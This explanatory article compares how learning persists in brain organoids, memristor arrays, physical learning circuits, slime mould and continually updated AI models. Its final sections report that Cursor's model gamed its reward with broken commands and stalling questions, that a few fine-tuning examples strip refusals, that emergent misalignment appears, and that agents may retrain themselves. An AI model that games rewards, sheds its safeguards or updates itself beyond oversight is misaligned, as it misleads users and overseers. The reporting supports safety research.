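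It is unclear why the skill faded. An organoid in a dish lacks most of the mechanisms that stabilise memories in an animal, and David Haussler, one of the study's leaders, suspects that long-term improvement will require organoids with several brain regions. Spontaneous bursts of activity during the rest period may also have undone the changes. Yaron and colleagues describe earlier work in which random background stimulation stopped bursts from disrupting new patterns in both living and simulated networks. The Santa Cruz group could try this kind of stimulation during the rest period.

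Alternatively, the training may have produced little that could be preserved. Robbins and colleagues mention spike-timing-dependent plasticity and short-term facilitation, which wears off by itself, as possible mechanisms. If the pulses mainly put the organoid into a temporary state in which it happened to balance well, adding brain regions or reducing the number of bursts would not make the skill last.

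### What stays in the software

The coaching program's estimates don't fade during the rest, because they are stored in a computer, and the preprint shows the program tracking them across the cycles of an experiment. When a new cycle starts, the organoid may be back at baseline, but the program still has a record of which pulses helped an hour earlier. The organoid and the program together could therefore regain the skill faster than before, even if the tissue had kept nothing.

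This could help explain why adaptive cycles were proficient about twice as often when all the cycles in the experiment were adaptive (45.4%) as when they alternated with other conditions (22.8%). The difference is odd because, if every organoid returned to baseline after each rest, the previous cycle shouldn't matter. In an all-adaptive experiment, the program gathers more results and keeps its estimates more up to date.

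There are other explanations. Random pulses in the cycles in between could have disturbed the organoids. The team also ran the all-adaptive experiments after seeing that adaptive training worked, so they may have used organoids or neurons that had already done well. Or the tissue may have kept something that didn't show up in its first few attempts but made relearning easier. Psychologists call this savings. A person who seems to have forgotten a list of words will often relearn it faster than they would learn a new one.

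An organoid that performed well in one cycle tended to do well in nearby cycles too, which suggests that something persisted in the tissue. Robbins and colleagues attribute this pattern to network states that lasted for hours. Such a state may make good performance more likely without preserving the skill itself, just as a person who has slept well may learn a dance quickly without remembering any steps from the day before.

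Resetting the program would help to separate these explanations. Before a randomly chosen half of the cycles, the researchers would set all the estimates back to their starting values. If the organoids improved more slowly in those cycles than in the others, the program had been carrying useful information across the rest periods. If they still improved faster than in their first cycle, the tissue had probably kept something from earlier training too.

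The program's estimates also go out of date, because the effect of the same pulses changed with the state of the network. Estimates saved one day might therefore be of little use a few days later, even with the same organoid. The program allows for this by giving recent results a lot of weight. After it has chosen an option ten times, the original estimate for that option contributes less than 3% of the weight in the current estimate.

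### Changes that last longer

Some changes in tissue outlast the pole-balancing skill by hours. *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces*, a review, describes an experiment in which Yang and colleagues stimulated neurons from the hippocampus once a second. Correlations in the neurons' firing lasted more than five hours afterward, although the neurons had no task.

| What changed | How long it lasted | Was it a skill? |
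|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing (Robbins and colleagues) | Back to baseline after 45 minutes | Yes |
| Pong (Kagan and colleagues) | Cultures appeared to relearn in each session | Yes |
| Responses between pairs of sites (Kumar and colleagues) | At least 90 minutes | No |
| Correlated firing (Yang and colleagues) | More than 5 hours | No |
| Firing rate after a chemical treatment | Largest between 6 and 24 hours | No |

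The longer-lasting effects are all changes in activity or connections. They show that tissue can stay changed for hours, which is necessary but not sufficient for keeping a skill. An organoid could have many altered synapses and still balance a pole no better than before.

 

*Connecting Brain Organoids to Build Dynamic Neural Networks* describes another lasting effect, in linked organoids. After a team used light to activate the organoids in a fixed order for 12 hours, the network's spontaneous activity began to echo that order. The organoids had no task, so this shows only that past stimulation left a trace. Starr (2026), in *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish*, reports that three connected human organoids learned something that others couldn't, but this doesn't establish how long they kept it.

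### A 48-hour claim without a source

In autumn 2026 the Polish technology site Geekweek reported that the protein BDNF (brain-derived neurotrophic factor) lets cells remember learned behaviour for up to 48 hours. BDNF helps neurons survive and strengthens synapses. If the claim is right, the behaviour lasted up to 64 times as long as the rest that erased pole balancing. Geekweek names no study for the 48-hour figure. The article cites the journal *Science* for a quotation from Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs, but not for that figure.

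The closest match is *Long-Term Potentiation and Closed-Loop Learning in Paired Brain Organoids*, a preprint by Rountree, Schmidt and colleagues, who joined pairs of human organoids by guiding the growth of nerve fibres between them. Adding BDNF increased long-term potentiation, and blocking NMDA receptors prevented it. The organoids also adapted their behaviour in a simple maze game, but only with added BDNF. Geekweek also mentions mazes, so its story may have begun with this preprint. The abstract gives no retention time, so the 48-hour figure remains a press report.

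A good score two days later would not be enough to show that the learning had lasted, because BDNF reaches the whole organoid and could make it more responsive in general. The researchers would also have to give the same dose to organoids that had never played the game, and show that the trained ones still did better after 48 hours without practice.

### Tissue can outlive its skills

Claims about how long organoids last are often about the tissue, which can survive far longer than anything it has learned. Laboratories typically keep organoids for a few months. Cottier's *‘Mini brains’ kept alive for years appear to age like real brains* describes a Harvard group that followed organoids for five years and then kept some for two more. The cells stayed diverse, and their gene activity changed much as it does in a developing human brain. The group was studying development and ageing and did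 not train the organoids.

A long life also gives the tissue more time to change. *Magnetically reshapable 3D multi-electrode arrays of liquid metals* reports recordings from a cortical organoid between the ages of two and six months. Its average firing rate rose about 27-fold, from 0.33 to 8.9 spikes a second. If a decoder treated one spike a second as a strong signal at two months, it would detect a strong signal almost constantly at six months. An old skill might then no longer work through the same decoder, even though the organoid was healthy.

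The pole-balancing experiments show the same gap between how long the tissue survives and how long the effects of training last, but over a shorter time. The longest experiment ran for more than 48 hours, and the organoid was still alive and active long after the effects of its first training cycle should have faded.

### Two tasks in one organoid

The best-known experiments didn't test whether learning accumulates across tasks. The organoids that balanced poles, the cultures that played Pong and those that navigated a grid each had one task, and nobody trained them on a second and then went back to the first. Robbins and colleagues found that different organoids arrived at similar patterns of activity while balancing the pole. They say their results reflect the flexibility with which the mammalian cortex switches between tasks, but this similarity doesn't show that any one organoid could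 switch.

The nearest result comes from cultures of cortical neurons that had no task. *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces* describes an experiment in which le Feber and colleagues stimulated cultures once every five seconds and found what they call parallel memory. A new stimulus changed the connections between neurons, while a repeated one left them in balance. A culture that has adjusted to two stimuli therefore seems to hold a trace of both. This is encouraging, but getting used to two stimuli is much easier than performing two tasks, which would require the culture to respond in a useful way.

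The Santa Cruz equipment could be used for a two-task experiment. Task A could be the existing pole. Task B could be a second pole with its own pair of input neurons but the same output neurons, and with the controls reversed, so that the output that pushes left in A pushes right in B. If B used the same inputs as A, no network could do both tasks, because the same signal would require opposite pushes. If B shared no neurons with A, the skill at A might survive only because training on B never affected the relevant connections.

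Timing is the main difficulty. If 45 minutes of rest returns the organoid to baseline, 45 minutes of training on B can't lower its score on A much further. The researchers would have to finish training on B and retest A while some of the skill at A remained, or find a way to make that skill last longer. They would need to measure how quickly it fades before training on B.

After learning A, an organoid would rest, train on B, or receive the pulses from another organoid's session on B, each for the same length of time. The last condition would show how much of the damage comes from stimulation unrelated to the organoid's own performance. The researchers would then test the organoid on A for a few episodes with the coaching program switched off.

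Suppose balancing time on A rises from 10 seconds to 40 during training, then falls to 30 after a rest, 24 after another organoid's pulses, or 18 after real training on B. Of the 22 seconds lost after training on B, 10 are due to time and 6 to the extra stimulation, so the remaining 6 are the best estimate of what learning B did to A. Backward transfer, the usual software measure, would count all 22 as forgetting caused by B. The estimate would mean little unless the organoid had also improved at B, because otherwise the test couldn't show whether it can keep both skills.

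If an organoid does return to baseline within an hour, this short retention lets the researchers run all three conditions on it several times, in random order, and compare the results within the same organoid. They would still have to reset the coaching program before each run and count each organoid, rather than each cycle, as one independent sample.

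## Other physical materials that adjust themselves

Nonliving hardware other than conventional chips can also learn. Engineers have trained arrays of memory devices and networks of transistors to do simple tasks by changing the devices themselves. Some have also tested how training on one task affects performance on another, which organoid researchers have yet to do. But these devices learn only while something outside them supplies training signals, and an operator can switch the learning off.

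*Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026) surveys materials ranging from light-based circuits and mechanical lattices to reacting chemicals and living neural tissue. In many of these systems, a program trains a digital model of the device and copies the settings across or, as in reservoir computing, trains only a readout, so the material itself doesn't learn. The electrical properties of memristors and self-adjusting circuits, however, change during training.

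### Memristors

A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. In one common type, a conductive filament runs through a thin layer of hafnium oxide. Voltage pulses can regrow the filament or dissolve part of it, which raises or lowers the conductance G (the inverse of resistance). A small reading voltage V then drives a current of G × V, so the device multiplies its input by a stored number. Currents from several devices add up where their wires meet, which gives the weighted sum that an artificial neural network needs.

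Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, used pulses of less than one volt, which only dissolve the filament. Each pulse therefore lowers the conductance slightly. To let a weight rise as well as fall, they stored it as the difference between two memristors:

$$w = s\,(G^+ - G^-)$$

Here s is a fixed scale. Suppose s is 0.1, G⁺ is 60 microsiemens and G⁻ is 40, which makes the weight 2. A pulse that lowers G⁻ by 0.5 microsiemens raises the weight to 2.05, and one that lowers G⁺ by the same amount reduces the weight to 1.95. The size of the step varies randomly from pulse to pulse, so the training program controls only the direction. If the correction it calculates is small, it sends no pulse.

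The task was to identify four species of bear in photographs. A conventional network, already trained, reduced each photograph to 32 numbers, and two layers of memristors learned to classify them. Accuracy averaged about 90% with each of three training methods, compared with about 94% for the same layers in ordinary software. In the memristor experiments, software chose the pulses and did the multiplications, using conductances measured on the chip. A one-layer version instead did its multiplications on the chip and averaged 69.5%, where guessing would score 25%.

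The memristors held their learned settings far better than tissue does. Of 3,456 devices set to between 16 and 100 microsiemens, 90.7% had drifted by less than 3 microsiemens after 90 days. One trained network lost no accuracy over two months, and another lost about three percentage points after one month. Testing also barely disturbed the weights. The team read every memristor in a trained network about 45,000 times in 25 hours, and accuracy stayed within roughly half a percentage point of its starting value.

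The same array could also learn to classify four kinds of bird, then return to bears, and so on. But the researchers reset every memristor before each switch, which erased the previous task, and they warn against calling this continual learning. One-way pulses make such resets hard to avoid. A training run used up to about 1,000 pulses per device on average, and a device's response becomes much less regular after 2,000 to 3,000 pulses. A device can therefore go through two or three runs before someone has to rebuild its filament. Rebuilding erases the stored weight unless a controller saves it first and writes it back afterward. *M2RU* (2025), which proposes a memristor design for continual learning, points out that the usual software remedies for forgetting are harder to apply in this kind of hardware.

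### Connections that work out their own corrections

A program calculated every correction in the bear experiment, but physicists at the University of Pennsylvania have built circuits in which each connection determines its own. *Laboratory Demonstration of Decentralized, Physics-Driven Learning* (Dillavou, Stern and colleagues, 2021) describes the first laboratory version, a network of variable resistors. The experimenters set the voltages at some points as inputs and read the voltage at another point as the output. The currents settle into the pattern that uses the least power, which sets the output voltage without a program calculating it.

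Training compares two states of the network. In the free state, the experimenters apply only the inputs. In the clamped state, they also hold the output at its target, or part of the way there. Each connection then changes its conductance by

$$\Delta G = \alpha\big[(V_F)^2 - (V_C)^2\big]$$

V_F and V_C are the voltage drops across that connection in the free and clamped states, and α is the learning rate. A connection becomes more conductive if its voltage drop is larger in the free state, and less conductive if the drop is larger in the clamped state.

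Take two connections in a row, with 4 volts at the top and 0 at the bottom. The output is the voltage in the middle, and the target is 3 volts. Both connections start with a conductance of 1, so in the free state the output is 2 volts and each connection has a drop of 2. Holding the output at 3 volts leaves a drop of 1 across the top connection and 3 across the bottom one. With α = 0.02, the changes are

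$$\Delta G_{\text{top}} = 0.02\,(2^2-1^2) = 0.06, \qquad \Delta G_{\text{bottom}} = 0.02\,(2^2-3^2) = -0.10$$

The conductances are now 1.06 and 0.90. When the experimenters release the output, it settles at 4 × 1.06/1.96, or about 2.16 volts, which is closer to the 3-volt target. Repeating the update brings it closer still. Once the output reaches 3 volts by itself, the free and clamped states are identical and the conductances stop changing.

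In *Physical Reinforcement Learning*, Dillavou and Mishra (2025) derive the rule from the network's total power use, which is the sum of G × V² (conductance times voltage drop squared) over all the connections. In the example, the power is 8 in the free state and 10 in the clamped state, because forcing the output away from where it would settle takes extra power. The update reduces this gap from 2 to about 1.4, and the gap disappears when the network produces the target unaided. How the total power depends on a connection's conductance can be calculated from the square of that connection's voltage drop alone. Changing the conductance also shifts the voltages elsewhere slightly, but they are already at the point of least power, where small shifts make almost no difference.

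Like the spike-timing rule in neurons, this rule uses only local information. But holding the output at its target changes voltages throughout the network, so information about the error can reach connections far from the output, a mechanism that neural cultures lack.

The drawback is that someone has to know the target. Dillavou and Mishra therefore simulated a network that learned from rewards instead. In a game with four situations and four moves, eight of ten runs ended with the best possible strategy. A real version would need extra hardware to store the previous situation and select the move with the highest output, so the network would not be learning entirely by itself.

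The laboratory circuits produce both states at once with two copies of the network, one free and one clamped, that always share the same settings. The 2021 version had 16 connections, each with 128 possible resistances. It learned to sort iris flowers into three species with over 95% accuracy, compared with 98% for a standard statistical method. In *Machine Learning Without a Processor* (2023), Dillavou, Beyer and colleagues replaced the resistors with 32 pairs of transistors. This network learned in about five seconds to detect when exactly one of two inputs is on, which no network of ordinary resistors can do. After training, it produced each answer in about a microsecond.

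A single switch turns learning on and off across the transistor network, so an operator can stop the training, then test and use the network as it is. But each transistor's setting is a voltage stored on a capacitor, which does not hold it well, so the settings keep changing even when learning is off. The team gives no figure for how long a learned task lasts and expects future versions to store the settings digitally.

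### Forgetting and drift in circuits

The 2021 network learned seven tasks in a row without a reset. It learned one of them three times and arrived at different resistances each time. This shows that the network could be retrained easily, but not that it could retain several tasks at once.

In *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, Ibrahim (2026) trained a simulated network to output 1 for one input pattern and 0 for another, then to do the reverse. The error on the first task rose from 0.081 to 0.494. No network could do both tasks, so some forgetting was inevitable. Across 20 simulated networks, the strongest uniform penalty on changes to the old settings cut forgetting from 0.257 to 0.036 but raised the error on the new task from 0.192 to 0.456. Second tasks that kept the two outputs in the same order caused little or no forgetting.

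Tasks can interfere even when they don't conflict. Chatterjee, Guzman and Liu (2025), in *Remembrance of Tasks Past in Tunable Physical Networks*, gave a simulated network two tasks with separate inputs and outputs. Training on the second almost completely erased the first, because every connection in the network changed. The researchers then let each connection change only when its training signal exceeded a threshold. These signals weaken with distance, so each task changed mainly the connections near its own inputs and outputs. The best threshold reduced the combined error by up to a factor of 100, with only 15 to 20% of the connections changing. This works only if the tasks are in different places and the network has spare connections. The result suggests that giving an organoid two tasks with separate neurons would not be enough to protect the first task. Experimenters also have no comparable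 way to set a threshold for the organoid's synapses.

Real circuits can also get worse at one task while they train on another. Dillavou, Guzman and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Understanding and embracing imperfection in physical learning networks* by training the transistor network on two tasks in alternation. In theory, the network should have found settings that suited both tasks and stayed there. When the researchers switched tasks every tenth of a second, the errors did stay fairly steady. When they spent 1.5 seconds on each task, performance on the other task got worse, and it kept getting worse after the error on the current task had levelled off.

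The cause was small flaws in the components, mainly an unwanted voltage of about 5 thousandths of a volt in one type of chip. While learning is on, this pushes a transistor's setting by about 2 volts a second. Unopposed, it would move a setting across its full range of about 5 volts in roughly two and a half seconds. Training opposes the push only where it would spoil the current task, and many other changes leave that task unaffected but ruin the other one.

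This is drift, as in tissue, but here the researchers could find its source. In a smaller circuit with two adjustable connections, they measured the push on each and put it into a mathematical model. The model closely predicted the errors without further adjustment, a kind of prediction nobody can yet make for a culture. The small circuit drifted even when it started at a setting that solved both tasks.

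The team reduced the problem by changing the training. In the usual method, the training signal shrinks as the output nears its target, until it is weaker than the unwanted push. The new method moves the clamped output by a fixed amount in the right direction and spends less time learning as the error shrinks. The network then sorted eight points into two groups without mistakes, even when the points were so close together that the usual method did badly. But the network switched between the groups thousands of times a second, so the test doesn't show that it would retain an old task through several seconds of training on another.

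### Slime mould, and adapting without a task

*Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould, is a single cell that can spread over hundreds of square centimetres. Fluid flows back and forth through its network of tubes, which thicken when they carry more fluid and wither when they carry less. In an experiment published in 2000, Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let the organism fill a maze with food at two points. It withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes until one tube remained along the shortest path.

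This is adaptation to surroundings, and the experiment wasn't designed to test learning. Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, points out that researchers have never tested the same slime mould twice in the same maze. Nobody can tell, therefore, whether a first attempt affects a second.

These systems also differ in whether the experimenter can choose the goal. When Dillavou and colleagues changed the target of a two-resistor circuit from 3.75 volts to 2.25 and then to 1, the output followed the target each time. The slime mould strengthens the tubes with the most flow, whatever the experimenter wants. Nobody trained the hydrogel that improved at Pong towards a chosen target either.

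*Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* defines learning in a way that can include organisms without neurons. A stimulus has to change the organism's internal state, and the organism then has to respond to the same stimulus in a different and appropriate way. Slime moulds meet this definition. They normally avoid quinine, a bitter substance, but they stop avoiding it after repeated harmless contact and start again after a period without it. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* (Nishi, Tero and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of change. There are also reports of learning in bacteria and other single-celled organisms such as *Paramecium*.

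Experimenters can alter a slime mould's network electrically too. In *Towards a Physarum learning chip* (Whiting, Jones and colleagues, 2016), a weak voltage alternating ten times a second increased the connectivity between the stimulated electrodes and reduced it elsewhere. The slime mould had no task to improve at, and neither did the rat cultures whose connections were altered.

### Mortal computation

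The materials differ most in how long a learned change lasts and whether anyone can copy it.

| | Memristor array | Self-adjusting transistor network | Slime mould | Neural tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Telling four bear species apart | Detecting when exactly one input is on, simple sorting | Getting used to quinine; finding the shortest path is adaptation | Pong, pole balancing, grid navigation |
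| Does it keep learning during use? | No, only when a program sends pulses | Only while the learning switch is on | It keeps adapting | It keeps changing, usefully or not |
| Does learning last without power or stimulation? | Yes, for at least a month | Poorly, because capacitors store it | Avoidance of quinine returns | Pole balancing was back to baseline after 45 minutes |
| Does a second task erase the first? | Yes, because researchers reset the array | Often, partly through drift | Not established | Not tested |
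| Can anyone read and copy the state? | Yes | Readable, and probably copyable | A cut piece becomes a clone, but nobody can read out a file of settings | No |

Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" in 2022 for knowledge that belongs to one piece of hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. In his definition, quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), the learned values in such a system "are only useful for that specific hardware instance". Ordinary software is immortal in this sense, because the same weights work on any suitable computer. *Mortal Computation* (2023) adds that the system's quirks are lost too.

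Knowledge can be mortal because nobody can read the settings, or because the settings work only in the device that learned them, since training has adapted them to that device's flaws. Hinton's definition is about the second reason.

The memristor array isn't mortal in either sense. Renaudineau and colleagues read the final weights of one trained network, rounded them to six levels and programmed them back into memristors by a conventional method. The reprogrammed network's accuracy was 90.1%, close to the original's 90.6%. But after 25 hours of repeated reading, it had lost nearly three percentage points, while the original had hardly changed. Two of the team's three training methods were variants of Forward-Forward, which Hinton proposed in the same 2022 paper as mortal computation. A method that suits mortal hardware can therefore still produce weights that someone can copy.

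The transistor network is a less certain case. Researchers can measure its settings, and *Microscopic imprints of learned solutions in adaptive resistor networks* (Guzman, Martins and colleagues, 2024) shows that measurements of a resistor network's physical response can capture everything relevant to the task it has learned. Some evidence also suggests that the settings would work in another device. The free and clamped networks consist of separate transistors with shared settings, and with the same inputs their voltages differ by only about a thousandth of a volt, or 1% of a typical voltage drop. A copy would probably work at first, but if someone turned its learning back on, the flaws in its own components would push its settings in different directions from the original's.

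Living tissue is mortal for both reasons. Even if someone could read the strengths of all its synapses, they couldn't copy them into another culture, because its cells and connections would be different. A slime mould comes closer to copying itself, since a piece cut from it becomes an independent clone within minutes, but the clone may not keep what the original had learned.

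## Software models that keep learning, and what happens to their safety behaviour

Developers can copy an ordinary AI model, train the copies in different ways, compare the results and return to the original. They can't do this with a neural culture, so most of the evidence on what continued learning does to safety comes from software. Even harmless training can weaken a model's safety behaviour, and the losses can add up over a series of updates.

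### How a released model can learn

The usual way to update a released model is to replace it. In an Arabic newspaper article on the pace of releases, *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, Sullivan (2026) counts a new flagship model from Anthropic every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days in the second half up to September. Shorter intervals leave testers less time between versions, but they don't prove that the technology is improving faster, because many releases by the large laboratories are cheaper or repackaged versions of an existing model.

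Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, works on a much shorter cycle. In March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, it described a system that further trains its Composer model using rewards derived from users' interactions with it. Cursor says the system can produce a new checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, every five hours. Each checkpoint is frozen while people use it, but someone who works all day could use two or three.

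A daily.dev summary of Cursor's post reports modest gains. Users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also learned to raise its reward without doing better work. It sent broken commands to avoid negative rewards and put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training material, using a method called SEAL. The model reads a short passage and writes notes on what follows from it. A program then fine-tunes the model on the notes (trains it further on a small set of examples) and tests it with questions about the passage, without showing it the text again.

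The model first has to learn which kinds of notes work. The researchers took 50 passages at a time and had the model write five sets of notes for each. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set, then trained the model to write more notes like the ones that led to the best answers. After two rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model's own notes worked slightly better than notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

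| Training material | Correct answers, one passage at a time | Correct answers, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's notes, before practice | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL, after practice | 47.0% | 43.8% |

A second result attracted more attention. A one-billion-parameter model's success rate on a set of visual puzzles rose from 0% to 72.5% after it practised choosing how to vary the examples and which training settings to use. Without that practice, it reached 20%. The 72.5% is the share of successful attempts, 29 out of 40, with five attempts at each of eight test puzzles. Mint misreported it as the share of puzzles solved. The researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the best settings chosen by hand.

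SEAL doesn't solve forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell, though they didn't collapse. The reward had depended only on the current passage, so the model was never trained to write notes that would protect older knowledge. The test covered facts and did not measure whether safety behaviour lasted.

Other designs let part of a model change while people use it. In Google's Titans, according to the publication Transformer, a small memory module updates its weights whenever the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen. Google's later Nested Learning design has several parts that update at different speeds. The Decoder notes that Google tested it on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

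In Google's "sleep" method, the model holds new information in temporary components while awake. During sleep, it takes no input. It moves the information into previously unused parts of the network, clears the temporary components, and then trains on examples it generates by mixing knowledge from different fields. Search Engine Journal reports that a model trained this way learned several new languages one after another with almost no loss of performance on the earlier ones.

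An implanted brain-computer interface more urgently needs updates during use, because the neural signals it reads change over time, much as those of cultured neurons do. Zhou and Basu (2025) designed a small decoder that keeps adjusting to these changes. In one version, only the last layer learns, so training takes 99% less arithmetic than when every layer learns.

### Learning through notes

Developers can also leave the model's weights unchanged and let it keep notes. Anthropic offers this to developers who build agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. In May 2026 it added a feature called "dreaming", in which the model reviews its notes between sessions, corrects mistakes and removes clutter. The feature was then a research preview, and developers could review the changes before they took effect, according to Techzine's *Anthropic introduces "dreaming" for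 Claude Managed Agents*.

Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) describes a test of such notes in the video game Pokémon Red. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, filled 413 files with nearly a million characters in about 10,000 steps and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Fable 5 wrote about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four badges. Fable 5 is a better model in many ways, so its note-taking can't explain the whole difference.

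The model got stuck because its notes placed a building on the east side of a mountain when it was on the west side. Each time the model left the building, it acted as if it had already crossed the mountain. It fell off the same ledge three times and then walked back to the previous town. In a dreaming session, the model compared its notes with the full log and corrected the mistake. It then crossed the mountain in just under 2,000 steps. This was a demonstration rather than a controlled trial, but it shows that stored information can make a model with fixed weights behave badly for a long time.

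Notes and weight updates also suit different kinds of learning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several methods on a series of changing tasks and finds that methods which rewrite the model's instructions adapt quickly to each new stage but do worse on later tasks. Reinforcement learning handles changing facts best, but noisy rewards can mislead it.

### Protecting old skills

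The three main remedies for forgetting are replay, restrictions on weight changes and extra capacity, as IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* explains.

Replay mixes some old examples into the new training data, so training corrects damage to old skills as it happens. A related method, distillation, trains the new model to match the old model's outputs. This works even without a list of correct answers, but it also preserves the old model's mistakes.

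The best-known restriction on weights is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i-w_i^*)^2$$

Here w* is a weight's value after the old task, and w is its value now. F estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 2 and training would move the weight by 0.1. If F is 10, the penalty is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so the move is worthwhile only if it lowers the error on the new task by more than 0.1. If F is 0.1, the penalty is only 0.001 and the weight can move almost freely.

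Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular way to add capacity. The developer freezes a table of weights, W, and trains only two much smaller tables, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain about 131,000 weights between them, less than 1% as many.

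The model's behaviour can still change when W is frozen, because every answer depends on W and BA together. In *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, Wu (2026) trained models on seven tasks and measured how far their internal responses to general maths and code moved from those of the original model. With two kinds of LoRA, the change grew with each task, reaching 64% and 97% for maths. When Wu wrote new knowledge only into a separate memory table, the change stayed at about 25% from the first task onward, but the new tasks could still interfere with each other inside the table.

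Training a model on its own answers tends to cause less forgetting than training it on answers from elsewhere, because its own answers are already close to what it would produce. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes this as a basic advantage for continual learning.

Too much protection can cause the opposite failure, loss of plasticity. If every task adds weights to the protected set, eventually few are free to learn anything new. Plasticity can also disappear even when no weights are protected. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If training pushes a unit so far that its input is always negative, backpropagation no longer corrects it, and it keeps outputting zero. Developers can reset such units, at some risk of losing useful ones. Loss of plasticity also matters for safety, because developers can't correct a model's behaviour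 through further training once it has stopped learning.

### What is in use, and what is still research

| Method | What changes | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New versions | Weights, before each release | Standard practice |
| Frequent training on user interactions | Weights, from one checkpoint to the next | In use at Cursor |
| Notes and stored memory | Text outside the model | In use |
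| Training material the model writes for itself (SEAL) | Weights | Research |
| Memory modules and "sleep" | Some of the weights | Research |

Early in 2026, Transformer quoted a prediction by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" that year. In October, Mint's columnist, a technology lawyer, wrote that laboratories had yet to ship models that learn from each user, and guessed that safety concerns were holding them back. Forgetting and cost are equally plausible reasons. SEAL needs 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate each set of notes and relies on ready-made questions with known answers. Adam Zweiger, one of its developers, told MIT EECS that fully deployed self-adapting models are "still far off".

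In September 2026 the security company Irregular reported that AI agents may retrain their own models, so operators may not always be the ones who decide on an update.

### Ten examples can be enough

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can easily weaken those refusals. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples chosen to cause harm can compromise a model's safety. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data with no harmful content also weakened refusals, although less severely.

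One explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. If the model begins with a refusal, it usually continues refusing. Further training that makes it start every answer helpfully can therefore remove the refusal without changing much else.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) examined the internal activity of an eight-billion-parameter model during training on ten harmful examples. The activity that normally accompanies refusals weakened rapidly, and the updates directly changed the parts of the network involved. The paper concludes that ordinary forgetting doesn't fully explain the loss. If that is right, a method that preserves general knowledge may still let refusals disappear.

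### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also have effects far outside its subject. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, so the measured rate depended heavily on the choice of questions.

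As a control, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but presented it as material for a security course. This copy showed far less of the broader misalignment, so the code alone could not have caused it.

One explanation is that the model infers from its training examples what kind of author to imitate. Insecure code offered without a good reason suggests a malicious or careless author, whom the model then imitates on other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests this by finding a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to such an author. Removing the pattern during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model with no harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the pattern was already in the model and that the harmful training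 used it.

In a third test, the researchers removed the same pattern from the weight updates instead of from the activity, and misalignment stayed at 26.6%. Training evidently produced the behaviour in another way, so this result is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to prevent the problem by restricting weight changes.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%, and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more honest. The better of two methods raised the honesty score to 79.4%, but 24.2% of answers were still misaligned. A tester who checked only honesty would have thought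 the repaired model was safer than the original.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same misalignment rate may misbehave in different ways. It proposes a benchmark that scores eight kinds of behaviour separately and compares each fine-tuned model with the original model and with a copy of it trained on harmless data.

Testers might eventually be able to predict some of this damage. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal response to a question before the narrow training helped predict how well it would answer that question afterwards. Testers could use such predictions to decide what to test first, but they would still have to test the trained model.

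### Safety over a series of updates

Most of these experiments involve a single round of training, but a model that keeps learning goes through many. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on medicine, law, computer code, finance and science in turn. After each subject, they calculated a safety score out of 100 by averaging the results of three tests, which covered refusals, truthfulness and freedom from bias.

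| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
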